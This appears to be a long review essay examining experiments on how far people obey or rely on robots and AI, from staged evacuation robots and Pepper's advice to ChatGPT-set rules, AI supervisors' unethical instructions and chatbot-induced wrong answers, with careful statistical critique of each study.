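People were also more likely to follow a humanlike robot that gestured a lot (69 per cent did) than less humanlike machines (46 to 49 per cent). The overall figure of 59 per cent averages these results, and would have been lower if fewer students had been given the humanlike guide. If the researchers divided the students evenly between a humanlike robot, a less humanlike one and one that switched itself off, each group had about 100 people. A gap of about 21 points would then have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 8 to 35 points, which is wide but excludes zero.

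This seems to contradict Haring's finding that a robot's shape made no reliable difference, but her civilian groups were too small to reliably detect a gap of this size. Her robots also differed mainly in looks, while the guide that did best in Merced both looked more human and gestured more. Gestures, particularly ones that point somewhere, may matter more than a head and arms. In the simulated drone strikes of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found that participants trusted the most humanlike robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

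Whether people followed the robot correlated more strongly with how much they liked it than with how intelligent they thought it was. They may have decided that they liked the robot because they had just trusted it with their safety. But if they followed it because they liked it, showing them that it is incompetent would not address their reason for following it.

Over half the participants in one of Holbrook's simulations delayed leaving because the robot had told them to stay, according to UC Merced. Staying takes no effort and is easy to justify, but in a fire it can be as deadly as walking towards a gunman.

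The weak point of all this work is that participants in a headset are in no real danger. They had also agreed to a simulation that might include a life-threatening emergency, so the gunfire cannot have been a complete surprise. Holbrook's laboratory has been adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make virtual injuries hurt. That would give people a real reason to avoid bad advice, though a much weaker one than a real fire does.

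### When errors do cost a robot its influence

Another experiment from 2026 appears to show the opposite. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026), mistakes reliably reduced both people's trust in a robot and its influence over their decisions. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, the humanoid robot from the experiments on robot authority, while a hidden operator controlled it. For half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured. For the others, it said the same kinds of things without moving.

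Each man had three rounds with the robot Pepper, each beginning with a chat about a topic such as travel or food. He then imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he had not picked. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's opinion and could change his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted him, went off topic, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

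The trade site humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that Pepper's influence score fell from 0.25 to 0.10 once the errors began. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) found that both the expressive and the motionless robot lost trust and influence, but people reacted to them differently. With the expressive robot, men who reported less trust also took less of its advice, and brain regions involved in thinking about other people became more active when it made mistakes. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, rose as trust fell. The researchers interpret this as wariness, though the analyses linking brain activity, hormone and behaviour were exploratory.

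The errors always came in the last round of the main experiment, and a man who had already heard Pepper disagree with him twice might have been less willing to give way a third time even if it had made no errors. The researchers checked the hormone result with the order varied and found small effects in the same direction. A 60 per cent drop in influence is probably too large for boredom alone to explain.

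Why did the Georgia Tech volunteers follow a robot that had just got lost, while the men at Drexel stopped taking advice from one that interrupted them?

Part of the answer is that the experiments measure different things. Topoglu's team measured how far influence fell after errors. Under the Merced method, everyone who gets bad directions has already seen the robot make errors, so the results cannot show how many more people would have followed a competent robot. Fifty-nine per cent followed the Merced robot despite its errors, but without them the figure might have been 60 per cent or 95 per cent. Pepper had only modest influence even when it made no mistakes.

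The errors also came at different points. The Georgia Tech robot got lost first and pointed to an exit later, whereas Pepper's errors were in the advice itself. Someone who hears a bad argument for taking the wrong item to a desert island can reject it without forming any view of the robot, so some of the lost influence may simply be a sensible response to worse advice. The Georgia Tech variants fit this reading, since the clearest sign of people refusing to follow the robot came among the 16 volunteers who saw the more serious failures, some of which happened during the emergency itself.

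The decisions were different too. The men at Drexel had already made a choice, had time to think, and were asked about their own taste in paintings, on which they were the experts. Someone who opens a door and finds smoke has no earlier choice to defend and only seconds to decide. Following whoever seems to know the way is a reasonable habit in that position and is hard to break.

Ullrich and colleagues' experiment, which involved no emergency, suggests that people judge a machine largely by how well it has done the task so far. They asked 110 people to imagine spending four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants could either take an enjoyable trip that left them out of contact or make a dull drive to another village to check that the cat had been fed. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row, and the cat died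 if they did not check. Trust rose quickly as the successful days added up, and people checked less. A demonstration of the robot's skills and reports from other users had little effect, or only a temporary one.

On this account, Pepper lost influence because it gave bad advice during the advice task, while the Georgia Tech robot's trouble finding a conference room did not reduce its influence as a fire guide. The Merced results fit less well, because getting lost on a tour of a building should make people less willing to follow the robot out of it. Comparing a competent robot with an incompetent one in the same emergency would show how much those errors mattered, provided the emergency was hard enough that some people refused to follow even the competent one.

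### Orange juice on the plants

Outside emergencies, people have more time to notice that a request is strange. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants visit a house where a companion robot behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then asked them to throw away somebody's unopened letters, pour orange juice on a plant and use another person's laptop.

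People who met the erratic robot rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were not clearly less likely to do what it asked. The type of request made more difference, in particular whether the participant could undo the result, as with letters put in a bin but not orange juice poured into soil.

The researchers lowered participants' trust in the robot, but behaviour barely changed. This is hard to explain if people follow a robot because they trust it. The participants may have been going along with the situation. They were guests in someone else's house, the robot evidently belonged there, and guests do not usually argue when told that the letters are rubbish. They may also have suspected that the letters and the plant were props.

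A study at Harvard avoided that last problem by approaching people who did not know they were in an experiment. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Most people who were alone did not help, but groups were more willing. When the researchers disguised the robot as a delivery machine from an invented food company, most lone passers-by let it in too. Some people who helped had considered that it might be carrying a bomb.

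Opening a door is a small favour, and the robot asked for it without claiming any right to give orders, so this is compliance rather than obedience. But the study is one of the few tests of whether strangers will do what a robot asks when there is no consent form or experimenter. The robot had little influence over people walking alone unless it had a plausible errand, which was made up for the study.

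### Was it the robot they trusted?

People in these studies, like those instructed by robot experimenters, may have trusted the institution behind the machine. Those in the staged fires may also have guessed that the fire was part of the study and done what they thought the study required.

If people are trusting the institution rather than the robot, changing the robot should make little difference while the institution stays the same. Salem's results fit that prediction, since errors lowered trust in the robot but hardly affected compliance. The main Georgia Tech experiment also fits, but only weakly, because everyone followed the robot. The Merced study is evidence against the prediction, because the same university ran every session and the share of people drawn into danger was still about 20 percentage points higher with the humanlike robot. Pepper also lost more than half its influence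 with no change in who ran the laboratory.

The most interesting case for this question is the Georgia Tech volunteers who were told that the robot had broken down. They heard this from an experimenter, the person with the best claim to speak for the university, so anyone who simply deferred to the researchers should have ignored the robot when the alarm went off. Yet only three of the 16 people across all the exploratory variants left by the marked exit. Perhaps the volunteers thought that a guide robot had a separate emergency mode, or that somebody had repaired it while they were reading. There were too few of them to support more than a suspicion that a robot can keep some influence after the people in charge have said it is broken.

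Trust in the building cannot explain why people let the robot into the dormitory, because letting it through the locked door went against the building's own rules. They may still have trusted whoever they imagined had sent the robot. The food-delivery disguise suggests that many did, since people were more willing to admit the robot when it seemed to have a believable owner, even though that owner did not exist.

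The evidence best fits a mixed account in which the setting gets people to go along with a robot, and the robot's manner and competence then raise or lower the compliance rate. This is a judgement from studies that differ in almost every respect. A fairly simple test would be to add a group that receives the same bad directions from a person or a wall loudspeaker, which neither the Georgia Tech nor the Merced design had. If people followed a lost human guide past the exits just as often, the problem would be that people follow guides in general, and the guide being a robot would explain very little.

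## Costly rules and unethical instructions from AI supervisors

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether it mattered if ChatGPT or a person had chosen a rule that cost people money to follow and benefited no one. People who follow an evacuation robot can hope that it knows the way out, but participants had no such reason to follow this rule.

### Paying to follow a pointless rule

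In their experiment, the coins task, a participant sees 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappears every second until the participant presses a stop button and keeps whatever is left. The screen also shows a minus sign that changes to a plus sign after 12 seconds, though participants don't know how long this will take. The rule is to press the button only after the sign changes. Someone who presses it immediately keeps $2.00, while someone who obeys keeps 80 cents at most, so obeying costs at least $1.20. Nobody enforces the rule. Stopping early doesn't save time, because participants have to wait out the remaining seconds.

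In December 2025, the researchers recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They told 487 of them that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and 490 that another American Prolific user had. This was true only in a limited sense, because the researchers already had the rule and had asked 291 Prolific users and ChatGPT whether they would impose it. Of the users, 28 per cent said yes, and ChatGPT said yes in 45 of 100 separate chats. Before starting, every participant had to answer a question about who had chosen the rule.

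When the rule came from ChatGPT, 64.3 per cent of participants obeyed it, compared with 63.9 per cent when it came from a person. The researchers had predicted that more participants would obey the rule when it came from a person.

The uncertainty in a difference between two proportions depends on its standard error:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The standard error here is about 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 points on either side of the observed difference. The true rate for ChatGPT could be anywhere from about 5.6 points lower than the rate for the person to 6.4 points higher. This range is far narrower than the one from the Polish shock experiment. Suri and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check whether the difference was small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 6.7 points because their related work suggested that participants'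 wish to please the experimenter could shift compliance by up to that much. The result passed, but it does not rule out a gap of 5 points, which some readers may consider important.

Participants also had less money at stake than it seems, because their bonus depended on only one of the study's four parts, picked at random. If each part was equally likely to be picked, giving up $1.20 in the coins task cost them 30 cents on average. The experiment does not show how many people would give up a day's pay to follow the same rule.

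### Why anyone obeys

Suri and colleagues explain the result using CRISP, a framework that Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, developed to explain compliance with rules. It can be written as

C = f(R, I, S, P)

where C is compliance, R is respect for rules as such, I is incentives, S is social expectations and P is social preferences, meaning concern for how one's behaviour affects others. Social expectations include what people think others do and what they think others approve of. A driver may stop at a red light because she respects traffic rules, fears a fine, expects other drivers to disapprove or does not want to hit anyone. At an empty junction at three in the morning, with no camera and no one to hit, only respect for the rule and a sense of what people expect are left.

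The coins task recreates the empty junction. Incentives favour breaking the rule, and concern for others plays no part because nobody else gains or loses. Under the framework, anyone who still obeys must do so out of respect for rules or because of social expectations.

To separate these, the researchers asked participants whether they would follow the rule if up to 20 per cent of others disapproved of breaking it, then 21 to 40 per cent, and so on. The answers could affect their bonus. With ChatGPT's rule, 35 per cent would have obeyed in every case, 18 per cent in none, and 36 per cent only once enough people disapproved. Average compliance rose from 44 per cent when hardly anyone disapproved to 74 per cent when nearly everyone did. For the person's rule, it rose from 44 to 80 per cent.

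The researchers then asked the same kind of question about how many others followed the rule. In all ten cases across the two sets of questions, slightly more people would have followed the person's rule than ChatGPT's, by about 3 points on average. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and no such gap appeared in the coins task itself, so any disadvantage ChatGPT has is small.

Most of this probably isn't obedience in the strict sense. Few people would think that an anonymous Prolific user has the right to give them orders, yet nearly two-thirds followed that user's rule. In earlier experiments by the same group, compliance hardly changed whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger. People seem to respond to the rule itself and pay little attention to who made it. So the result shows that ChatGPT's name doesn't put people off following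 a rule, but not that they accept ChatGPT as an authority. Participants' general attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed its rule. As in the experiments with robot experimenters, the rule also reached them in the instructions of a university study.

### Does it help to feel close to the machine?

Participants also showed how close they felt to ChatGPT and to other Prolific users by sliding two circles together on a screen. On an 11-point scale, they rated their closeness to ChatGPT at 3.9 and to other users at 5.7.

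Of the participants who felt relatively close to ChatGPT, 67 per cent obeyed its rule in the coins task, compared with 62 per cent of those who felt distant. This difference could easily be due to chance, as could a similar one for the person's rule. Closeness was more strongly linked to compliance when participants said what they would do if others obeyed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. In those answers, each extra point of closeness went with about 2 percentage points more compliance, whether the rule came from ChatGPT or a person. For example, if 61 to 80 per cent of others disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 82 per cent of those who felt close to it said they would obey, compared with 62 per cent of those who felt distant.

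This could account for the 3-point gap in those answers. People felt nearly 2 points less close to ChatGPT than to other users, and at 2 percentage points for each point of closeness, that would produce a gap of about the same size. The gap also disappears when the researchers adjust for closeness. But participants rated their closeness after making all their choices. Someone who likes going along with things may follow more rules and also report feeling closer to everybody, without one causing the other.

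Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes research in which users liked a more personable AI but were more likely to obey one that sounded robotic. If closeness caused compliance, people should have obeyed the friendlier AI more. The result does not directly contradict that explanation, though, because someone can find a chatbot friendly without feeling close to it. The students at Merced, by contrast, were more likely to follow a robot into danger if they liked it. Together, these results do not show that making a machine likeable makes people obey it.

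### An order to cut a single parent's pay

In the coins task, participants who obeyed could at worst waste their own money. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, tested how people respond to instructions that would harm someone else. They ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

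In the first experiment, participants imagined working as a human resources officer at a company that needed to cut salaries. They read about Jamie Williams, a personal assistant on $38,500 a year and the single parent of a two-year-old, and recommended a pay cut of between $0 and $5,000. Their supervisor then told them to make it $4,151, because a single parent would probably take more days off than other employees. For some participants the supervisor was Alex Davie, a senior human resources specialist, and for others it was CompNet, an AI program. Both were responsible for the participant's performance reviews and promotion. Participants then gave their final recommendation.

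The researchers measured how far people moved towards the instruction:

adherence = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (instruction − first choice)

A score of 0 means that the participant did not move, and 1 means that they did exactly as instructed.

| Experiment | Participants | AI supervisor | Human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined pay cut | 491 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Same, with the AI made more or less humanlike | 443 | 0.27 for both versions | 0.37 |
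| Same, with the human made more or less thoughtful | 447 | 0.27 | 0.42 if thoughtful, 0.26 if not |
| Bonus for a supposed partner | 320 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The human supervisor had more influence in every experiment, except when the researchers described him as lacking empathy and being poor at thinking things through. The differences were modest. At the average scores in the original experiment, someone who first suggested cutting Jamie's pay by $1,000 would raise the cut to about $1,756 for the AI supervisor and about $1,977 for the human. Most people resisted most of the instruction from either supervisor, but even the AI moved them about a quarter of the way towards an openly discriminatory decision.

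The researchers designed the last experiment in the table to make the choice feel real. They paired participants and asked each to recommend a bonus of up to a dollar for their partner, based on how well they expected the partner to do in a concentration task. An invented profile described the partner as an unemployed single parent with a young child. A human or AI "survey instructor" then sent a chat message predicting a poor performance and recommending 8 cents. Participants did not know that everyone would receive the same payment whatever they recommended.

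This removes the objection that people were only imagining what they would do, but it makes the instruction look more like advice. The message was worded as a prediction, and participants believed they would earn extra money for correctly predicting their partner's performance. Someone who lowered the bonus may therefore have relied on the forecast without feeling any duty to obey. The scoring formula also gives the same result for someone who gives way to a boss and someone the boss has persuaded. The experiments by Lanz and colleagues are therefore good evidence that the AI had less influence, but weaker evidence that it had less authority.

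### Did the AI seem to lack a mind?

Lanz and colleagues propose that people see less of a mind in an AI, meaning less ability to plan ahead and to feel things such as compassion, and so do not accept it as a judge of moral questions. They also considered other explanations, including fear that the supervisor would take revenge, but perceived mind was most closely related to what participants wrote about their decisions.

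The follow-up experiments support this only in part. Giving the AI a human name, a humanlike voice and supposed emotions raised participants' ratings of its mind from 2.47 to 3.29, still well below the human's 4.37, but adherence stayed at 0.27. The human described as bad at thinking things through scored almost a full point higher on mind than the AI he was compared with, yet people followed his instructions no more than the AI's. That description also made him sound incompetent, which is a good reason to ignore a supervisor regardless of how much mind he seems to have.

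In an exploratory analysis of the original experiment, people who said they normally obeyed their bosses without question showed a larger gap in obedience between the human and AI supervisors. As with Haring's Air Force cadets, a habit of deferring to people may not carry over to machines. More surprisingly, the gap was also larger among people who expected AI to bring benefits than among those with reservations about it.

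### Can both results be right?

One study found that it made no difference whether an instruction came from an AI, and the other that people followed an AI less. This is unlikely to be chance alone. Lanz and colleagues report standardised differences (d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.24 in the original experiment and 0.29 in the one with bonuses. A common way to convert these into a difference between proportions is

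ln(odds ratio) = d × π/√3

Applied to the 63.9 per cent who followed the person's rule in the coins task, this gives an expected drop of 10 to 13 points for ChatGPT. The observed result rules out a drop of more than about 6 points. The conversion is rough, because one study measured a yes-or-no choice and the other a partial adjustment, but the two situations probably do differ in some way.

The obvious candidate is harm. A person who thinks that a computer has no business making moral decisions has nothing to object to in a rule about plus signs, but plenty in an order to penalise a single parent. Lanz and colleagues read their results this way, and Suri and colleagues themselves suggest that people might care more about who set a rule if it involved discrimination or safety. But if people specifically rejected machines in moral matters, even a mediocre human boss should have had more influence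 than CompNet, and he did not. The high obedience to the robot in the Polish shock experiment is also awkward for this explanation, though that test was probably too easy. (Experiments in which a chatbot encourages people to cheat raise a similar question about harm, but there people also profit from doing as it suggests.)

The human in each comparison may matter more. In the coins task, ChatGPT was compared with a stranger who had no authority or expertise and nothing to gain. CompNet was compared with an experienced specialist who might have known Jamie personally, had his own goals and could be disappointed in the participant. The robots in Manitoba and in Haring's studies were also obeyed less than people with some standing. On this view, people treat a machine much like a person they have no reason to listen to. This would also explain why participants followed CompNet no less than the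 human boss when the researchers made him sound inept.

This second explanation fits more of the evidence, but it rests on comparing studies with different tasks. Nobody has tested whether people respond differently to the same instruction from a stranger, a respected boss and an AI. The two explanations also make different predictions about a harmless but costly order at work. People should obey an AI boss as much as a human one if harm is what matters, but less if the human's standing matters.

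### Algorithms that direct real work

Workers who get daily instructions from software are in a different position from participants in either study. In CRISP terms, their incentives usually favour compliance, because their pay or job may depend on it. Someone in charge has also clearly approved the system.

The clearest figures come from warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm prescribes which items go in which box and in what order. Hu, Van Mieghem and two co-authors (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Sometimes the workers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In other cases, the prescribed packing was too complicated for them to follow, or they did not want to follow it. These were practical workarounds, so they are weak evidence of how workers would react to an order they thought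 was morally wrong.

The researchers then tested a new algorithm that took these habits into account. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that, for the packages where deviation was most likely, workers departed from the original algorithm's instructions 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 24.5 per cent for the new version. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5 per cent. The new algorithm increased compliance by giving workers instructions they were more willing to follow, which did not require them to see it as a greater authority.

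Experience also changes how people respond. On an American grocery-delivery platform, newcomers relied heavily on an algorithm's recommendations about which orders to take. Experienced workers deviated from them more and developed their own strategies, even as they became more efficient. Because these were suggestions, following them was reliance rather than obedience. But the pattern matters for laboratory studies, which nearly always measure how people respond to a machine they have just started using. A single session may overstate how far workers will follow a machine after six months if they learn where its instructions are poor, or understate it if the machine turns out to be right most of the time.

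In workplaces, it is particularly hard to separate obedience to software from obedience to the people who installed it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), an ethnography of Amazon warehouses, describes managers and algorithmic tracking as tightly linked. It calls this arrangement "conditional algorithmic management" because workers' experience depends on the manager's decisions as well as the software's output. Managers became the only source of unpredictability for workers, who turned to online communities to make sense of the system.

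Managers can also penalise employees for disagreeing with an algorithm. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports a controlled experiment by researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, in which managers wanted decision-makers to follow AI advice even when it was poor. An employee who expects a penalty for ignoring the software's advice has a reason to follow it even if she trusts her own judgement more and doesn't see the machine as an authority. A packer who can see that the prescribed box is too small may try it anyway to avoid explaining to her manager why she chose another.

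## How much people change their judgements on AI advice

Lanz and colleagues scored how far people followed a supervisor's instruction using a formula from research on advice. In the standard advice experiment, a participant makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Participants can ignore the advice, and many experiments reward them for accuracy, so using it is reliance rather than obedience. Experiments in which a machine gives orders are far rarer, and newspapers sometimes report the advice experiments as if they were about obedience.

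The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that someone weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, and she changes her answer to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45.

According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards another person's estimate, which makes them less accurate than they could be. When the adviser is a person picked at random, the best policy is generally to average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Someone who moves halfway towards a machine's estimate may therefore be using a second opinion sensibly.

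People also follow advice more closely when the adviser sounds good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 48 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's when the description suggested a good adviser, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 32 per cent when it suggested a poor one.

The average weight people give to advice doesn't show how many of them adopt a machine's answer outright, which is what matters most for studying obedience. An average of 0.45 could mean that everyone moved a little less than halfway towards the advice, or that 45 per cent of people adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, separated these possibilities in more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Overall, people compromised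 most often and fairly few adopted the advice outright, but in some studies they rejected it more often than they compromised.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The debate about machine advice started from two findings that seem to contradict each other. In one, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

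As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than a human forecast. The aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, although other researchers have often cited it as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Pepper's loss of influence at Drexel fits this pattern, but no human adviser made the same errors there for comparison.

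In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw a figure of 163 pounds, which was the average guess of earlier participants and a pound off the correct answer. Participants gave this advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. The woman in the example above, who moved to 152 pounds, would have moved only to 149 if she had given the advice a weight of 0.30.

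The same preference appeared when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed who would find whom attractive. Researchers who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

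Recent meta-analyses suggest that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27). If either condition was missing, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI was more favourable than about 61 per cent of responses to humans in the first case, and less favourable than about 69 per cent of them in the second.

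MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or judging when a painting was made, but prefer humans for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending a film, even where AI performs equally well. The researchers expl​ain these preferences by how capable AI seems and how personal the task is. They had coders rate both for each study, so the explanations fit the existing results but still need direct experimental tests.

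Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results covering more than 119,000 people and found a small but shrinking reluctance to accept AI. Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but rated AI and human advice about equally when they only had to evaluate it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* likewise found that people favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. This is another reason to be careful with studies in which people watched videos of robots and said what they would do.

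These comparisons are all between AI and human advisers, so they don't show how often people follow a machine when it is the only adviser available. Someone who would prefer a doctor's opinion may still follow software's advice when no doctor can be reached.

### Random advice about drone strikes

Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people would change their judgements on the advice of a robot that agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants saw a series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, the robot said whether it agreed. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes, and they never found out whether they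 had been right.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in an online version (423 people). They almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65.0 per cent online, but accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent after the robot disagreed. Summaries of the study usually give a fall from about 70 to about 50 per cent, but this applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed.

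The online figure of 41.3 per cent is puzzling. If people had reversed 67.3 per cent of their answers regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have been

0.650 × 0.327 + 0.350 × 0.673 = 0.448

The paper reports that people were less likely to reverse correct answers, which should have left accuracy higher still. The real drop was probably somewhat smaller, unless participants started out more accurate on the trials in which the robot disagreed.

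Given what participants believed, changing their answers was reasonable. In the online version, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. They did have one clue that it was unreliable. If a person is right with probability p and a robot with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The chance that the robot and a person agree is one half only if one of them is guessing. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have agreed with a person who was right 70 per cent of the time on about eight of the 12 trials, whereas this one agreed on about six. Few people would notice such a small difference, and those who did might conclude that they themselves were guessing.

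People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that participants trusted its competence rather than deferring to it as an authority. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so they may have rated the robot as intelligent to justify having changed their answers. Many of those who switched also seem to have been unsure at first, and to have gone along with the robot without becoming much surer that it was right. Their confidence went from 49 out of 100 to 48 in the laboratory, and rose only from 50 to 54 online. Participants who kept their answers had been much more confident to begin with, at about 66.

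The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so a stranger giving random advice might have had as much influence. The participants also had no training for this kind of decision. They do seem to have taken it seriously, since they were more reluctant to change their minds when they had judged the people in the image to be civilians than when they had judged them to be enemies.

### Right and wrong answers from a chatbot

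Following a machine's bad recommendation is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. A nurse shows this bias if she gives the wrong dose because a screen displays it, or if she overlooks an allergy because the software gave no warning.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint, argue that chatbots encourage a broader tendency they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no thought. They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

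In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, while 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden prompts made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

These percentages cover only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chat. They opened it for 54.4 per cent of the puzzles on which it would give a correct answer and 52.8 per cent of those on which it would give a wrong one. People therefore followed the chatbot on about 42 per cent (0.528 × 0.798) of all the puzzles for which it would give a wrong answer. The 79.8 per cent figure is a share of puzzles, not people, and the chatbot answered questions but gave no instructions. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Korkutucu araştırma*, a Turkish newspaper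 article, wrongly reported that 79.8 per cent of participants had carried out the AI's faulty instructions to the letter.

The 79.8 per cent also includes people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents and then reads the same answer in the chat counts as having followed the AI. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first experiment and in a later one with 450 people. Some participants in the later experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

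| | First experiment | Later experiment, no reward or feedback | Later experiment, reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8 | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Chatbot gives correct answer | 71.0 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Chatbot gives wrong answer | 31.5 | 30.7 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when people worked alone. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened it, the whole loss came from the 52.8 per cent of puzzles on which they did, and accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). On that assumption, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they missed roughly a quarter of the puzzles that they would have got right alone. This is a serious effect, but far smaller than the figure of 79.8 per cent suggests.

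People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those who worked alone.

With reward and feedback, people rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent without them. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender, but the accuracy figures support this less clearly. Reward and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles alone. When the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, their accuracy was 19 points lower than when they worked alone, compared with 12 points lower for people without reward or feedback. They may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they were solving more of the puzzles themselves.

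People seem not to have developed algorithm aversion, even though feedback also let them see when the chatbot had misled them. When they consulted it, people with feedback followed its correct answers slightly more often than people without feedback did, 92.2 per cent of the time compared with 87.6. They seem to have become better at checking its answers.

Time pressure made little difference. In another experiment, with 485 people, those who had 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 74.6 per cent for those with no limit. This is weak evidence against the idea that people follow a lost evacuation robot because they have no time to think, though a 30-second limit on a puzzle puts people under much less pressure than a smoke-filled corridor does.

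### Do humanlike machines have more influence?

Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, ran four experiments on whether people follow an AI more when it seems human. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw the AI's answers and could change their own. The more humanlike they thought the AI was, the less often they changed their answers to match it. In the second, participants heard an AI's view on everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges, in a humanlike or machine-like voice. They liked the humanlike voice better but followed the machine-like one more.

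Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, in the sense of seeing machines as more objective than people. On this view, making a machine seem human removes one of its advantages as an adviser. Logg's results fit this, since people gave the same number more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

The other two experiments provide less evidence about advice. One used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or gain at the other's expense. Participants became less cooperative over time with the humanlike AI but not with the machine-like one. They may have been more inclined to retaliate against an opponent that seemed human, which has little to do with obedience. The last experiment, a simulated drive in a self-driving car, was the most realistic, and participants did not consistently obey either kind of AI. The claim that people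 obey machine-like AI more than humanlike AI therefore rests mainly on trivia answers and moral judgements.

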